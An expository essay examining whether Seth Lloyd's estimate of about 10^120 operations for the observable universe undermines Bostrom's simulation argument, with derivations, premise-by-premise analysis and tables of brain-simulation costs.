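# Seth Lloyd's limit on the universe's computation as an objection to the simulation argument

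## The simulation argument and its premise about computing power

The simulation argument concerns how many minds like ours live inside computers. Its conclusion is that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations at our level survive to build enormously powerful computers, almost none of the survivors want to simulate people like their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave the argument its standard form in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. Its short central calculation depends on the engineering claim that an advanced civilisation would have enough computing power to run vast numbers of such simulations.

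One objection to that claim comes from physics. *Computational capacity of the universe*, a 2002 paper by the physicist Seth Lloyd, estimates that everything within our cosmic horizon (roughly, the region from which light has had time to reach us) can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations, and that a quantum computer would need at least as many to simulate all of it. If simulating a world takes as much computation as the world itself performs, nobody could run many such simulations, and perhaps not even one. Bostrom agrees that simulating a whole universe at the quantum level is out of reach, but denies that anyone would have to. The strength of the objection depends on which step of the argument the computing requirement affects.

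### Posthuman civilisations and conscious programs

Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman once it has acquired most of the technology that physical laws and limits on matter and energy allow. He sets no date for this stage, and says the argument works equally well for someone who expects it to be hundreds of thousands of years away. An ancestor-simulation has conscious inhabitants and simulates the whole mental history of humankind or of a similar civilisation.

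Bostrom explicitly assumes that simulated people could be conscious. He bases this on substrate-independence, the idea from the philosophy of mind that a mind needs the right computational structure but not carbon-based neurons. He needs only a fairly weak version of it. It need not be a necessary truth, and a program that merely behaves like a person need not be conscious. It is enough if a computer has experiences when it reproduces the processes of a human brain in suitably fine detail, for instance synapse by synapse. Chemicals smaller than a synapse matter to thought, but on this view they affect experience only through their influence on the brain's computational activity, so a simulation may leave them out if it gets that influence right. Anyone who rejects substrate-independence can reject the simulation argument on that ground, because a simulation without conscious inhabitants raises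 no question about who we are, however little computation it takes. The objection from Lloyd's bound grants substrate-independence and disputes the argument's claim about how much computation a simulation would take.

### Operations, bits and powers of ten

The computation needed for a simulation is measured in operations. An operation is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit, the smallest unit of information, from 0 to 1. Lloyd's example is the spin of an atomic nucleus, which registers a bit by pointing up or down and performs an operation when a magnetic field flips it. He counts any change of a system to a fully distinguishable state as an operation, so he can measure the computation of a gas cloud in the same units as that of a laptop.

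The numbers are too long to write out, so they are given as powers of ten. For example, 10^42 is a 1 followed by forty-two zeros. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding the exponents, and dividing means subtracting them. A difference of three in the exponent is therefore a factor of a thousand, and it is easy to miss that 10^120 is 10^60 times as large as 10^60. It also matters whether a figure is a total or a rate. A computer's speed is a rate, in operations per second, and multiplying it by the running time gives the total number of operations.

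For scale, Lloyd made a deliberately generous estimate of how many operations all the world's computers had performed in the two years or so before he wrote. He assumed 10^9 machines, each running at 10^9 clock cycles a second with 10^5 operations per cycle, for 10^8 seconds, which gives a total of 10^31 operations. The same machines held about 10^21 bits. These figures describe 2001 and are long out of date.

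Bostrom needs estimates of the computing rates of human brains and future machines. For a brain, he cites one estimate of 10^14 operations per second, scaled up from the computation needed to reproduce a piece of the retina, and another of 10^16 to 10^17, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. For the machine, he uses an estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. He chose this cautious figure because it assumes only design principles that engineers already understand, and he thinks such lower bounds are much safer than guesses at the maximum. Even with the highest estimate for the brain, one such computer would match the computing rate of 10^25 brains.

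### The formula

Let f_p be the fraction of human-level technological civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, N the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it gets there. For each civilisation, then, there are on average H people who live unsimulated lives of our sort. There are also f_p × N × H who live simulated ones, since each ancestor-simulation repeats the whole earlier population. The fraction of all such people who live in simulations is

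f_sim = f_p N H / (f_p N H + H).

H appears in every term and cancels. Bostrom then splits N in two. He writes f_I for the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I for the average number that the interested ones run, so that N = f_I N_I and

f_sim = f_p f_I N_I / (f_p f_I N_I + 1).

Everything now hangs on the product f_p f_I N_I. A large number divided by itself plus one is nearly 1, so a large product puts nearly everyone in a simulation. Suppose that N_I is extremely large, as the figures for planet-sized computers suggest. Then the product is large too, unless one of the fractions in front of N_I is small enough to cancel it. At least one of these must therefore be true:

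1. f_p ≈ 0: almost no civilisations reach the posthuman stage.
2. f_I ≈ 0: almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. f_sim ≈ 1: almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to move from the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations, f_sim, to the probability that you live in one. Under this principle, if you know the fraction but have no information about which group you are in, your confidence that you live in a simulation should equal that fraction. Similarly, someone who knows only that 30 per cent of people carry some unnoticeable stretch of DNA should be 30 per cent confident of carrying it. The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, disputes the principle, partly by arguing that seeing a real table may give a person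 evidence that a simulated person lacks. His objection concerns what you should believe given a value of f_sim, whereas the objection about computing power concerns the value itself.

Bostrom defends the three-way conclusion throughout, not the claim that we live in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that he thought we probably do not. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the idea a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure.

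### What happens when N_I is small

If one civilisation in ten reaches the posthuman stage (f_p = 0.1), one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations (f_I = 0.01), and each interested civilisation runs a million of them (N_I = 10^6), then the product is 1,000 and f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. A million is modest by Bostrom's estimates. He calculates that one ancestor-simulation would take at most 10^36 operations, so a single planetary computer could run a million of them in a second.

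Now hold both fractions still and let only N_I fall.

| N_I | f_p f_I N_I | f_sim |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

An N_I of 0.001 means that a thousand interested civilisations run one ancestor-simulation between them. With f_p and f_I unchanged, about one person in a million then lives in a simulation. The result doesn't depend on using a fraction as small as 0.01, which might already seem rather close to zero. If every civilisation survives and every survivor is interested, so that f_p = f_I = 1, an N_I of 0.001 still gives an f_sim of only about 0.001, and all three alternatives are false. The formula gives the right fraction for any N_I, but the three alternatives follow from it only if N_I is huge.

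It became clearer how huge the number of simulations must be when Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, found a mistake in the original formula. H cancels only if civilisations that run simulations have about as many early inhabitants as civilisations that do not. Suppose a universe has two civilisations. The first produces 999 times as many people as the second but dies out early, while the second goes on to run a thousand ancestor-simulations. Since f_p is one half, the formula puts the simulated share of all people at 0.998. Counting the people gives 0.5, because the thousand simulated populations add up to the same number as the two unsimulated ones.

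Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first assumes that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, and they show that the conclusion survives a difference of up to a factor of a million. The second compares only people at our own point in history, close to the first fast computer processors. Both repairs keep the claim that simulators could run enormous numbers of simulations. The first depends on that claim more than the 2003 version did, because if the populations differ by a factor of a million, it takes a million simulations just for simulated people to equal unsimulated people in number.

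### Where the cost enters

N_I is roughly the number of operations that an interested civilisation devotes to ancestor-simulations, divided by the number that one simulation takes. Doubling the operations needed per simulation halves N_I but doesn't change f_p or f_I. If one simulation takes more operations than the civilisation can ever perform, N_I is zero.

The computer scientists Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, rebuilt the formula so that budget and price both show. They count individual people where Bostrom counts whole histories, and the number of simulated people for each real one comes out as

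f_Civ f_Ded f_Eff R_Cal / (1 + C_Env).

In the numerator, f_Civ is the fraction of a civilisation's people, over its whole history, who have access to mature computing technology, and f_Ded is the share of their computing power that they give to simulating minds. f_Eff accounts for inefficiency in the hardware. R_Cal is the number of brains that one person's share of matter could simulate in real time if it computed at the physical maximum. That maximum is about 10^50 operations per second for a kilogram, and simulating a brain takes about 10^16, so R_Cal would be about 10^34 if each person's share were one kilogram. In the denominator, C_Env is the computation needed to simulate a person's surroundings, as a multiple of that needed to simulate the person's mind.

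If the three fractions multiply to one in a billion, the numerator is still 10^25, and simulated people would outnumber real ones by that factor if simulating their surroundings took no computation. They lose their majority only when the surroundings take more than about 10^25 times as much computation as the minds. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue that if the simulated physics resembles the simulators' own, and the machine computes it down to the smallest scale, C_Env grows so large that even R_Cal cannot offset it. The dispute over Lloyd's bound is fundamentally about how large C_Env has to be.

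### A premise, and not one of the alternatives

Someone who thinks ancestor-simulations would need an impossible amount of computation can reject every option on Bostrom's list. They can believe that civilisations commonly flourish for ever and very much want to simulate their ancestors, and also that we do not live in a simulation. The objection denies that N_I is huge, and Bostrom needs a huge N_I to show that at least one of the options is true.

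Bostrom's wording sometimes obscures this. In the abstract of his paper, the second alternative is that any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of ancestor-simulations, which would be true if none had enough computing power. Even his definition of f_I mentions individuals with "sufficient resources". On that reading, the three-way conclusion survives any objection about computing power but becomes uninteresting. Yet he interprets the second alternative as requiring a strong convergence among advanced civilisations, such as a shared loss of the desire to run simulations or a reliably enforced moral ban. A shortage of computing power requires no convergence of motives. The definition of "posthuman" can cause similar confusion. Bostrom and Kulczycki tie the word to the possession of powerful simulation technology, so if no such technology can exist, no civilisation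 is posthuman and f_p is zero, even if none has died out.

Other philosophers have listed the computing problem separately. Weatherson names "unexpected barriers to computing power" alongside extinction and loss of interest as things that could keep simulated people from outnumbering humans, though he thinks none of them likely. In *Précis of Reality+*, David Chalmers uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that prevents the creation of many more humanlike beings in simulated worlds than in unsimulated ones, and he counts excessive demand for computer power among the blockers. In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he observes that Bostrom rules this blocker out by assumption, and calls the division between Bostrom's assumptions and his alternatives "fairly arbitrary". Chalmers would rather conclude that either we live in a simulation or some sim blocker exists. The objection about computing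 power therefore supports one of Chalmers's alternatives, whereas it challenges an assumption in Bostrom's version. In both versions, if the objection succeeds, we could be unsimulated even without extinction or a universal loss of interest in running simulations.

Bostrom is inconsistent about how much the premise matters. Early in the paper he describes his survey of future computing power as "not philosophically necessary", but a reason to take the rest seriously. Yet he refers back to that survey for the size of N_I when he derives the alternatives, and his closing section bases the result on the enormous computing power of posthuman civilisations, which he calls an "empirical fact". The derivation supports the closing section's view that the result depends on computing power, since the alternatives do not follow if N_I is 0.001.

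The premise is empirical, and people in a simulation might have misleading evidence about the computers outside it. Bostrom answers this by considering both cases. If we live in a simulation, then simulations are evidently possible and the third alternative is true. If we do not, we can take our evidence about computing at face value, and the original reasoning goes through. In the second case, the universe we observe is the base universe, the unsimulated one in which any computer running a simulation would have to exist. Its physics, from which Lloyd derives his bound, therefore limits the computing power available for simulations.

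## The 10^120 limit and the objection drawn from it

In quantum mechanics, the less energy a physical system has, the more slowly it can change. Lloyd multiplies the fastest possible rate of change for all the energy within our horizon by the age of the universe to get the largest number of operations that can have taken place so far.

### From energy to operations

The rate comes from the Margolus–Levitin theorem. A system with average energy E above its ground state (its state of lowest energy) takes at least πħ/2E seconds to move to a fully distinguishable state, meaning one that some measurement could tell apart from the original with certainty. The reduced Planck constant, ħ, is about 10^−34 joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second.

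Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, gives the proof in a few lines. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels E_n with weights p_n that add up to 1. Let S(t) be the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t, so that S = 0 means the two are fully distinguishable. The real part of S is the sum of p_n cos(E_n t/ħ), and the imaginary part is minus the sum of p_n sin(E_n t/ħ). For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = E_n t/ħ and summing over the levels gives

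Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, both its parts are zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, or t ≥ πħ/2E.

Parallel computing doesn't raise this limit. If a computer divides its energy among N logic gates, each gate runs N times more slowly and the total rate stays the same.

To apply the theorem to the universe, Lloyd takes the volume within the horizon to be c³t³, where c is the speed of light and t the age of the universe. Matter of density ρ has an energy of ρc² per unit of volume, so the total energy is ρc² × c³t³. Dividing by ħ gives the number of operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

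operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

He deliberately ignores factors such as 2 and π. He then simplifies the formula by noting that the universe is close to its critical density, at which it has just enough energy to expand for ever. That density is about 1/Gt², where G is the gravitational constant. Substituting it for ρ gives

operations ≈ t²c⁵/Għ = (t/t_P)²,

where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects are equally important.

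Lloyd uses an age of 10^10 years, or about 3 × 10^17 seconds, and a density of 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre. The first formula then gives about 2 × 10^119 operations and the second about 3 × 10^121. They differ because 1/Gt² is roughly 150 times the density used in the first. The figure of 10^120 is therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude or two. This hardly matters for the objection, which uses the same number for the operations a simulation would need and the operations available to run it.

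The total number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, because more matter comes within the horizon. In the first few hundred thousand years, when radiation dominated, any expanding region contained more energy at earlier times, but Lloyd shows that this period adds a finite number of operations, too few to change the total beyond the accuracy of his estimate. Including gravitational energy would at most double the total, though this step is provisional because the theorem belongs to quantum mechanics and physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

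Lloyd's other figure, 10^90 bits, is a limit on memory. The number of bits a system can hold depends on its maximum entropy, which measures how many distinct states it could be in. Matter would reach its maximum entropy if it all turned into radiation. The entropy of radiation with energy E in a volume V is proportional to E^(3/4) V^(1/4). For the energy and volume within the horizon, this gives (ρc⁵t⁴/ħ)^(3/4). The number of bits is thus the number of operations to the power 3/4, or (10^120)^(3/4) = 10^90. If gravity can also store information, the limit rises to the area of the horizon measured in Planck units, or about 10^120 bits. Confirming this figure would also require a quantum theory of gravity.

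### Three readings and one objection

Lloyd interprets his numbers in three ways. They are an upper bound on the total computation that matter in the universe can have performed so far. They are also a lower bound on the operations and bits that a quantum computer needs to simulate the universe directly. If one regards the universe as a computer, they describe its own computation. Lloyd considers the first two interpretations uncontroversial and the third debatable. The objection needs only the first two. If a simulation requires at least 10^120 operations and nobody can perform more than 10^120, nobody can run many simulations.

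The same point holds for a single kilogram. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd's 2000 paper, calculates how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if all its mass were available as energy. That energy is mc², about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. On the second reading of the later paper, directly simulating another kilogram in real time would require that entire rate. Bostrom's planet-sized computer performs 10^42 operations per second, so the simulation would take about 500 million of them. Running it more slowly would reduce the number of operations needed per second but not the total number.

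Set out in full, the objection has four premises:

1. A faithful simulation of our universe takes at least as many operations as the universe can itself have performed, about 10^120.
2. No computer can perform more than about that number.
3. The simulators live under the same physics as we do.
4. The simulation must be a full-fidelity simulation of everything within our horizon, so that it computes every physical degree of freedom all the time.

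If all four premises are true, a single simulation would use up the whole computing capacity of a universe like ours. N_I, the number of simulations an interested civilisation runs, would be at most one, and zero for any civilisation that controls only part of its universe. Bostrom denies the fourth premise and says that critics who assume it, including Vazza (2025), miss the point.

Lloyd did not put this objection forward, and his paper does not discuss Bostrom. In a short essay of the same year, *Is the universe a quantum computer?* (2002), he even concluded that because the universe can be simulated with finite resources, it is hard to tell apart from an enormous quantum circuit. Neukart, Indset and colleagues make a related argument in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*. They argue that a computer will run out of resources if it obeys the same laws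 as the universe it simulates and is smaller than that universe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares the size of a simulated universe with that of its simulators' universe, an argument that bears on the third premise.

### Premise 1: the cost of a faithful simulation

Lloyd's lower bound applies to direct simulation, in which the computer uses one of its own degrees of freedom for each one in the simulated system and follows them all through time. He leaves open how much overhead this involves. Nobody knows how hard it is to simulate quantum gravity, for instance. Any overhead raises the number of operations required above 10^120.

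A classical (non-quantum) computer would do far worse. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and describing N qubits in full takes 2^N numbers. For 300 qubits that is about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than the 10^90 bits that all the matter within our horizon can hold. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) cites work by Ringel and Kovrizhin on an effect in certain quantum materials that would be exponentially hard to simulate on a classical computer, and suggests that one could take this as evidence against a classical simulation. Bostrom answers that the simulators could use quantum computers, and Lloyd's lower bound is already calculated for a quantum computer.

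A simulation could also need fewer than 10^120 operations. The figure of 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a kilogram counts all the energy of its rest mass, but in a stone almost all of that energy stays locked up in particles that persist unchanged from one second to the next. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each nucleus and computing through the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons, could perform about 10^40 operations per second. A simulator who took the persistence of particles for granted might need only about that many. If the same saving applied everywhere, the number of operations needed to simulate the universe would fall from 10^120 to around 10^109.

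This helps the simulators only if their own computers do better than ordinary matter. A computer made of ordinary matter can't compute with the energy in its rest mass either, so it would take about a kilogram of computer to simulate a kilogram of world. A computer that turned all its mass into usable energy could simulate some fifty million tonnes of ordinary matter per kilogram. Lloyd describes such a machine as having the temperature of a thermonuclear explosion, about a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in every 10^10 operations, removing the errors would require 4 × 10^26 watts to flow through a one-litre box, roughly the power output of the Sun.

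Some systems also allow mathematical shortcuts. One formula gives the position of a frictionless pendulum a million years from now, without computing the swings in between. A simulator could use such formulas wherever they exist and still get every detail right. Lloyd's argument does not rule this out, because his lower bound applies to computers that follow the system's evolution step by step. But weather and brains are not simple systems like pendulums, and the objection loses little if shortcuts exist only for simple systems. The first premise is therefore plausible for direct simulation, but it has not been proved for all methods that would give the same result.

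### Premise 2: the limit on the simulators' computers

Lloyd's limit covers only the past, whereas a posthuman civilisation would compute in the future. By his formula, a universe ten times as old as ours could have performed a hundred times as many operations. However, the accelerating expansion of our universe will carry most of its matter out of reach.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), calculated how much information a civilisation could still process. They imagine it sending out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light, which convert the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Only an eighth of the volume within the horizon is close enough for the radiation to get back, and the expansion of space reduces the radiation's energy by seven eighths on the way. The civilisation collects about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Processing each bit takes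 a minimum amount of energy that depends on the temperature, and the temperature can't fall below a certain level because the horizon of an accelerating universe gives off faint radiation. Dividing the collected energy by the minimum needed per bit at that lowest temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future.

Krauss and Starkman point out how close this comes to Lloyd's figure for the past, but the two numbers count different things. Theirs assumes that processing a bit uses up energy. In Lloyd's calculation, an operation needs energy, but that energy can be reused afterwards. At the Margolus–Levitin rate, 3.5 × 10^67 joules would be enough for 2 × 10^101 operations per second. A computer that had this much energy and never lost any would pass 10^120 operations after about 150 billion years and could keep going.

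A real computer would make errors, and correcting them takes energy. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, show that however rare the errors are, the fresh memory and energy needed to correct them grow in proportion to the length of the computation. They conclude that a black hole would make a hopeless computer, because it performs far more operations than the number of errors it has room to store. By the same arithmetic, if a computer made from all the matter in the universe performed 10^120 operations and had room for 10^90 discarded bits, it could tolerate less than one error in 10^30 operations. Even computing with almost no energy loss might not help for ever. Krauss and Starkman had argued earlier, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, that a civilisation with a finite supply of information can perform only finitely many different computations,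 after which it must repeat itself.

In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Jordan (2017) challenged the link between energy and speed on which Lloyd's ceiling depends. Lloyd counts an operation whenever a system moves to a fully distinguishable state. Jordan designed a quantum computer that does not have to make such a move at every step. A clock in the machine tracks the computation's progress. It is in a combination of many readings at once, which moves forward like a broad wave. If the wave is about as wide as the number of steps, the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states during the whole computation. The longer the computation, the more steps per second the machine performs for each unit of energy, and this ratio has no upper limit.

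Jordan doubts that our universe permits unlimited computing speed. He suggests that assuming a maximum qubit density and a maximum signal speed would restore a limit, and he leaves open whether his design could tolerate noise. Adding gravity can make the limit stricter than Lloyd's. In *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, Gambini, Porto and Pullin derive a maximum a thousand times lower for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing. But Jordan's result means that the second premise doesn't follow from energy alone. Without further assumptions, 10^120 limits how often the universe can have changed from one distinguishable state to another, and a computer may be able to take more steps than that.

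### What a universe can compute in principle

The physicist David Wolpert has shown that a computer can simulate the universe that contains it without contradiction, even though the simulation would have to include the computer, which would contain another simulation, and so on. If this were a contradiction, the objection would not need Lloyd's numbers. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) assumes that a computer could calculate how a universe evolves and that the universe can contain a computer able to run any program. It then applies Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result that lets a program use its own complete description, to show that such a universe can contain a computer that simulates the whole of it, including the computer itself.

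Wolpert's proof concerns what is computable, not whether the computation fits within Lloyd's bound on the number of operations. Wolpert assumes a memory that its users can extend without limit, and explicitly sets aside whether our physics allows such a machine. His simulation also falls behind the universe it simulates, so the people running it would see a delayed version of themselves. This delay matters because Neukart and colleagues, who rule out an exact simulation of our universe from within, have in mind one that runs ahead of events and predicts them. A computer limited to 10^120 operations that takes more than a second to reproduce each second of the universe's history could never catch up. Self-simulation is thus logically possible, but that does not reduce the amount of computation Bostrom's argument requires.

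### Premise 3: the physics of the simulators

The third premise is the easiest to deny. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) points out that people inside a simulation do not know what resources exist outside it, or whether a number that looks enormous to them is trivial there. Bostrom agrees that the physics of the base universe might allow far more powerful computers than ours does. Lloyd's bound therefore cannot rule out that we are in a simulation.

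Lloyd's limit can still weaken Bostrom's argument, because his two-case defence relies on our physics. He needs to show that N_I is huge only in the case where we are not simulated, and in that case the third premise is true. Someone who answers the limit by supposing a richer base universe may be right about that universe, but is no longer arguing from evidence about what computers can do.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that Bostrom can't consistently use this evidence. In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2012), Birch observes that the argument requires us to have good evidence about the physical limits of computation but no good evidence that we have real hands. He thinks that splitting the problem into two cases does not solve it, and he adapts Bostrom's comparison with an unnoticeable stretch of DNA. Suppose you hear that 60 per cent of people carry it,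 but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you have no reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to trust the 60 per cent. If you do have such a reason, you should use it instead of guessing from the percentage.

Birch also rejects the idea that powerful computers in our world would at least put a lower limit on the power of the simulators' computers. The simulators could give a single simulated observer the experience of living in a world with such machines without building them. For all that observer could tell, simulating one person might take a computer the size of a galaxy. This counts equally against using Bostrom's estimates and Lloyd's to describe a world outside ours. But if we are not simulated, Lloyd's bound still limits what our descendants can do.

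In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson points out that our descendants' computers would have to fit inside our universe, so the universes they simulated would presumably be smaller than ours, with fewer bits and operations. By the same reasoning, if we are simulated, the simulators live in a universe larger than ours and are not our descendants. Aaronson thinks this undermines the original intuition, which began with what our descendants could do. Bostrom's definition of an ancestor-simulation is broad enough to include simulators from another civilisation, but their computing power is then a matter of speculation. Aaronson acknowledges some ways out, though he finds them "metaphysically confusing". One is that our universe is only a low-resolution approximation, in which the simulators do not compute distant galaxies in much detail.

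## The reply that only what observers perceive need be computed

Lloyd's figure of 10^120 quantifies a difficulty that Bostrom had already conceded. Bostrom's draft of May 2001, from the year before Lloyd's paper appeared, calls simulating the entire universe at the quantum level "obviously infeasible" unless someone discovers radically new physics, and the 2003 paper repeats the phrase.

Bostrom rejects the objection's fourth premise, that a simulation must compute every physical degree of freedom within our horizon all the time. He requires only that simulated people, "interacting in normal human ways" with their surroundings, notice nothing irregular. An observer-limited simulation meets this standard by computing its inhabitants' minds and only as much of their surroundings as they could notice.

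### What the computer leaves out

In Bostrom's scheme, the computer simulates brains continuously, down to the level of neurons or a little below. It simulates everything else in less detail, depending on what people can observe. It leaves out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. It stores stars and galaxies in highly compressed form, with only the few properties that people can observe from Earth or from spacecraft in the solar system. Everyday objects in inhabited places may need continuous simulation, but only at the scale of tables and walls.

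A simulation need not compute microscopic detail until somebody observes it. The image from an electron microscope has to look right, but the person using it usually can't check whether it is consistent with unobserved parts of the microscopic world. Bostrom makes an exception for devices such as computers, which turn unobserved microscopic events into results that people can verify. A simulation may have to model these devices down to their individual logic elements.

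To supply detail in time, the simulators must know when someone is about to look. Bostrom assumes that they can keep track of what every person believes at every moment. If anyone notices a mistake, the simulators can edit that person's memories, or go back a few seconds and run the scene differently. Even running every second of history ten times would only multiply the total computation by ten, which is a small factor when the margins are dozens of powers of ten.

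Omitting what observers don't perceive greatly reduces the computation needed. By Lloyd's estimate, ordinary matter performs about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, and Bostrom's planet-sized computer performs 10^42 operations per second. That computer could simulate only about a hundred kilograms of matter atom by atom in real time, which is the mass of one large man. It could run 10^25 brains if it computed only the activity of neurons.

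In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom compares such a program to computer games, which typically draw only what a player can see. Some games also use procedural generation, creating the landscape only when a player gets there, so the world can be far larger than the part the machine has to compute. He expects superintelligent AI to perfect these techniques, invent details as the simulation runs and patch any inconsistencies. The observers' brains are part of the program, so the simulators could read every sensory neuron and anticipate where someone was about to turn their attention.

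A simulation can sometimes save computation without leaving anything out. *Simulation Inferences*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off. A program called Hashlife stores recurring patterns and reuses the results, so it can run the game enormously faster than a program that works out every cell at every step. Branwen also describes emulators, programs that imitate old game consoles. An early emulator of one Nintendo console ran on a 25-megahertz processor, but it was somewhat inaccurate and needed modified games. A much more accurate one needs 1,600 megahertz. A simulation of the 1972 game *Pong* down to its transistors can't reach real-time speed even at 3,000 megahertz. Ignoring the components saves a lot of computation, but people noticed the early emulator's faults.

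Bostrom thinks dreams make convincing simulations more plausible. The human brain produces dreams without any technology, and they usually fool the dreamer despite wild anomalies. A dreamer also knows what waking life is like, while a simulated person may never have experienced any other world. But a dream has to convince only one sleeping person, whereas a simulated Earth would have to appear consistent to billions of people who are awake and compare what they observe.

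### The cost of every human life

Bostrom estimates how many operations an ancestor-simulation would need by multiplying the total time people have lived by the computing rate of a brain. He assumes 100 billion people, 50 years for each and 30 million seconds in a year, which makes 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life. At 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain, the total is between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37 operations.

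The paper's total of 10^33 to 10^36 is about fifteen times too low for the factors it lists. Bostrom's 2001 draft had the same error, and it also counted 3 million seconds in a year instead of 30 million, giving a total of 10^32 to 10^35. The published version corrected the seconds and raised the total tenfold, but did not fix the first error. This does not harm the argument, which Bostrom says would hold even if the estimate were off by several orders of magnitude.

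Bostrom takes the planet-sized computer from a 1999 manuscript by Robert Bradbury. Its speed of 10^42 operations per second looks modest for its size when compared with another design he cites, Eric Drexler's processor the size of a sugar cube, which would carry out 10^21 instructions per second. Reaching 10^42 would take 10^21 of these processors, which would fill a cube a hundred kilometres on each side, about a millionth of the Earth's volume. Drexler's figure excludes cooling and power supply, but a planet would have plenty of room for both.

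At 10^42 operations per second, the computer could run an ancestor-simulation in 15 microseconds, using the high estimate of the operations required. It could run nearly 70,000 of them in a second, fewer than the million that Bostrom's own total implies. The same computer would need 10^78 seconds, or about 2 × 10^60 times the present age of the universe, to perform 10^120 operations.

### How much detail a brain needs

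This estimate depends on how much detail a simulated brain needs to be conscious, which nobody knows. Bostrom accepts that the simulation could require more computation if it has to include the inner workings of synapses and of dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals. He also expects some reductions, because the brain probably contains a lot of redundancy to compensate for its noisy components, and a computer with more reliable parts could do without it.

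Later estimates vary widely. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 operations per second, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and notes that including dendrites and the brain's slower chemical processes would add orders of magnitude. Joseph Carlsmith, in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. But a machine might perform that well without having experiences, which the simulation argument requires, so the higher estimates are the more important test.

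The highest estimates come from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Its figures run from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three of the roadmap's levels of detail. The simplest simulates the pulses that neurons send one another (a spiking neural network), the next simulates electrical activity within the cells (electrophysiology), and the third also simulates the small molecules involved in metabolism (the metabolome). The table multiplies each rate by 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life.

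| Brain detail | Operations per second per brain | Operations for all human lives | Time on the planet-sized computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate in the 2003 paper | 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^34 | 15 nanoseconds |
| High estimate in the 2003 paper | 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^37 | 15 microseconds |
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^38 | 0.15 milliseconds |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^42 | 1.5 seconds |
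| Metabolome | 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^45 | 25 minutes |
| Top of the roadmap's range | 10^30 | 1.5 × 10^50 | about 5 years |
| Physical maximum for 1.4 kg | 7 × 10^50 | 10^71 | 10^29 seconds |

Many of these estimates are in floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on numbers with many digits. Each takes a large number of elementary logical operations, so counting those instead would raise the totals by a few powers of ten.

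The last row gives the figure if simulating a brain takes all the computation that physics allows for its mass. Lloyd's limit for a kilogram implies a maximum of about 7 × 10^50 operations per second for a 1.4-kilogram brain. Simulating all human lives would then take about 10^71 operations, which is still 10^49 times fewer than 10^120. If Lloyd's limit holds, no discovery about the brain could raise the number of operations needed to simulate these minds on a quantum computer much above 10^71, apart from overhead.

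Bostrom's planet-sized computer would be much too slow in that extreme case, since 10^29 seconds is more than two hundred billion times the age of the universe. The simulators would need machines far closer to the physical limits. At 10^30 operations per second per brain, though, Bostrom's computer would finish one history in about five years and some 200 million in a billion years.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard use figures based on the physical maximum for computation instead of a particular machine, and these also allow very detailed brains to be simulated. A computer with the mass of one human brain, running at a billionth of that maximum, could simulate 140 billion brains in real time at 10^30 operations per second each. That is more brains than there are people in Bostrom's estimate.

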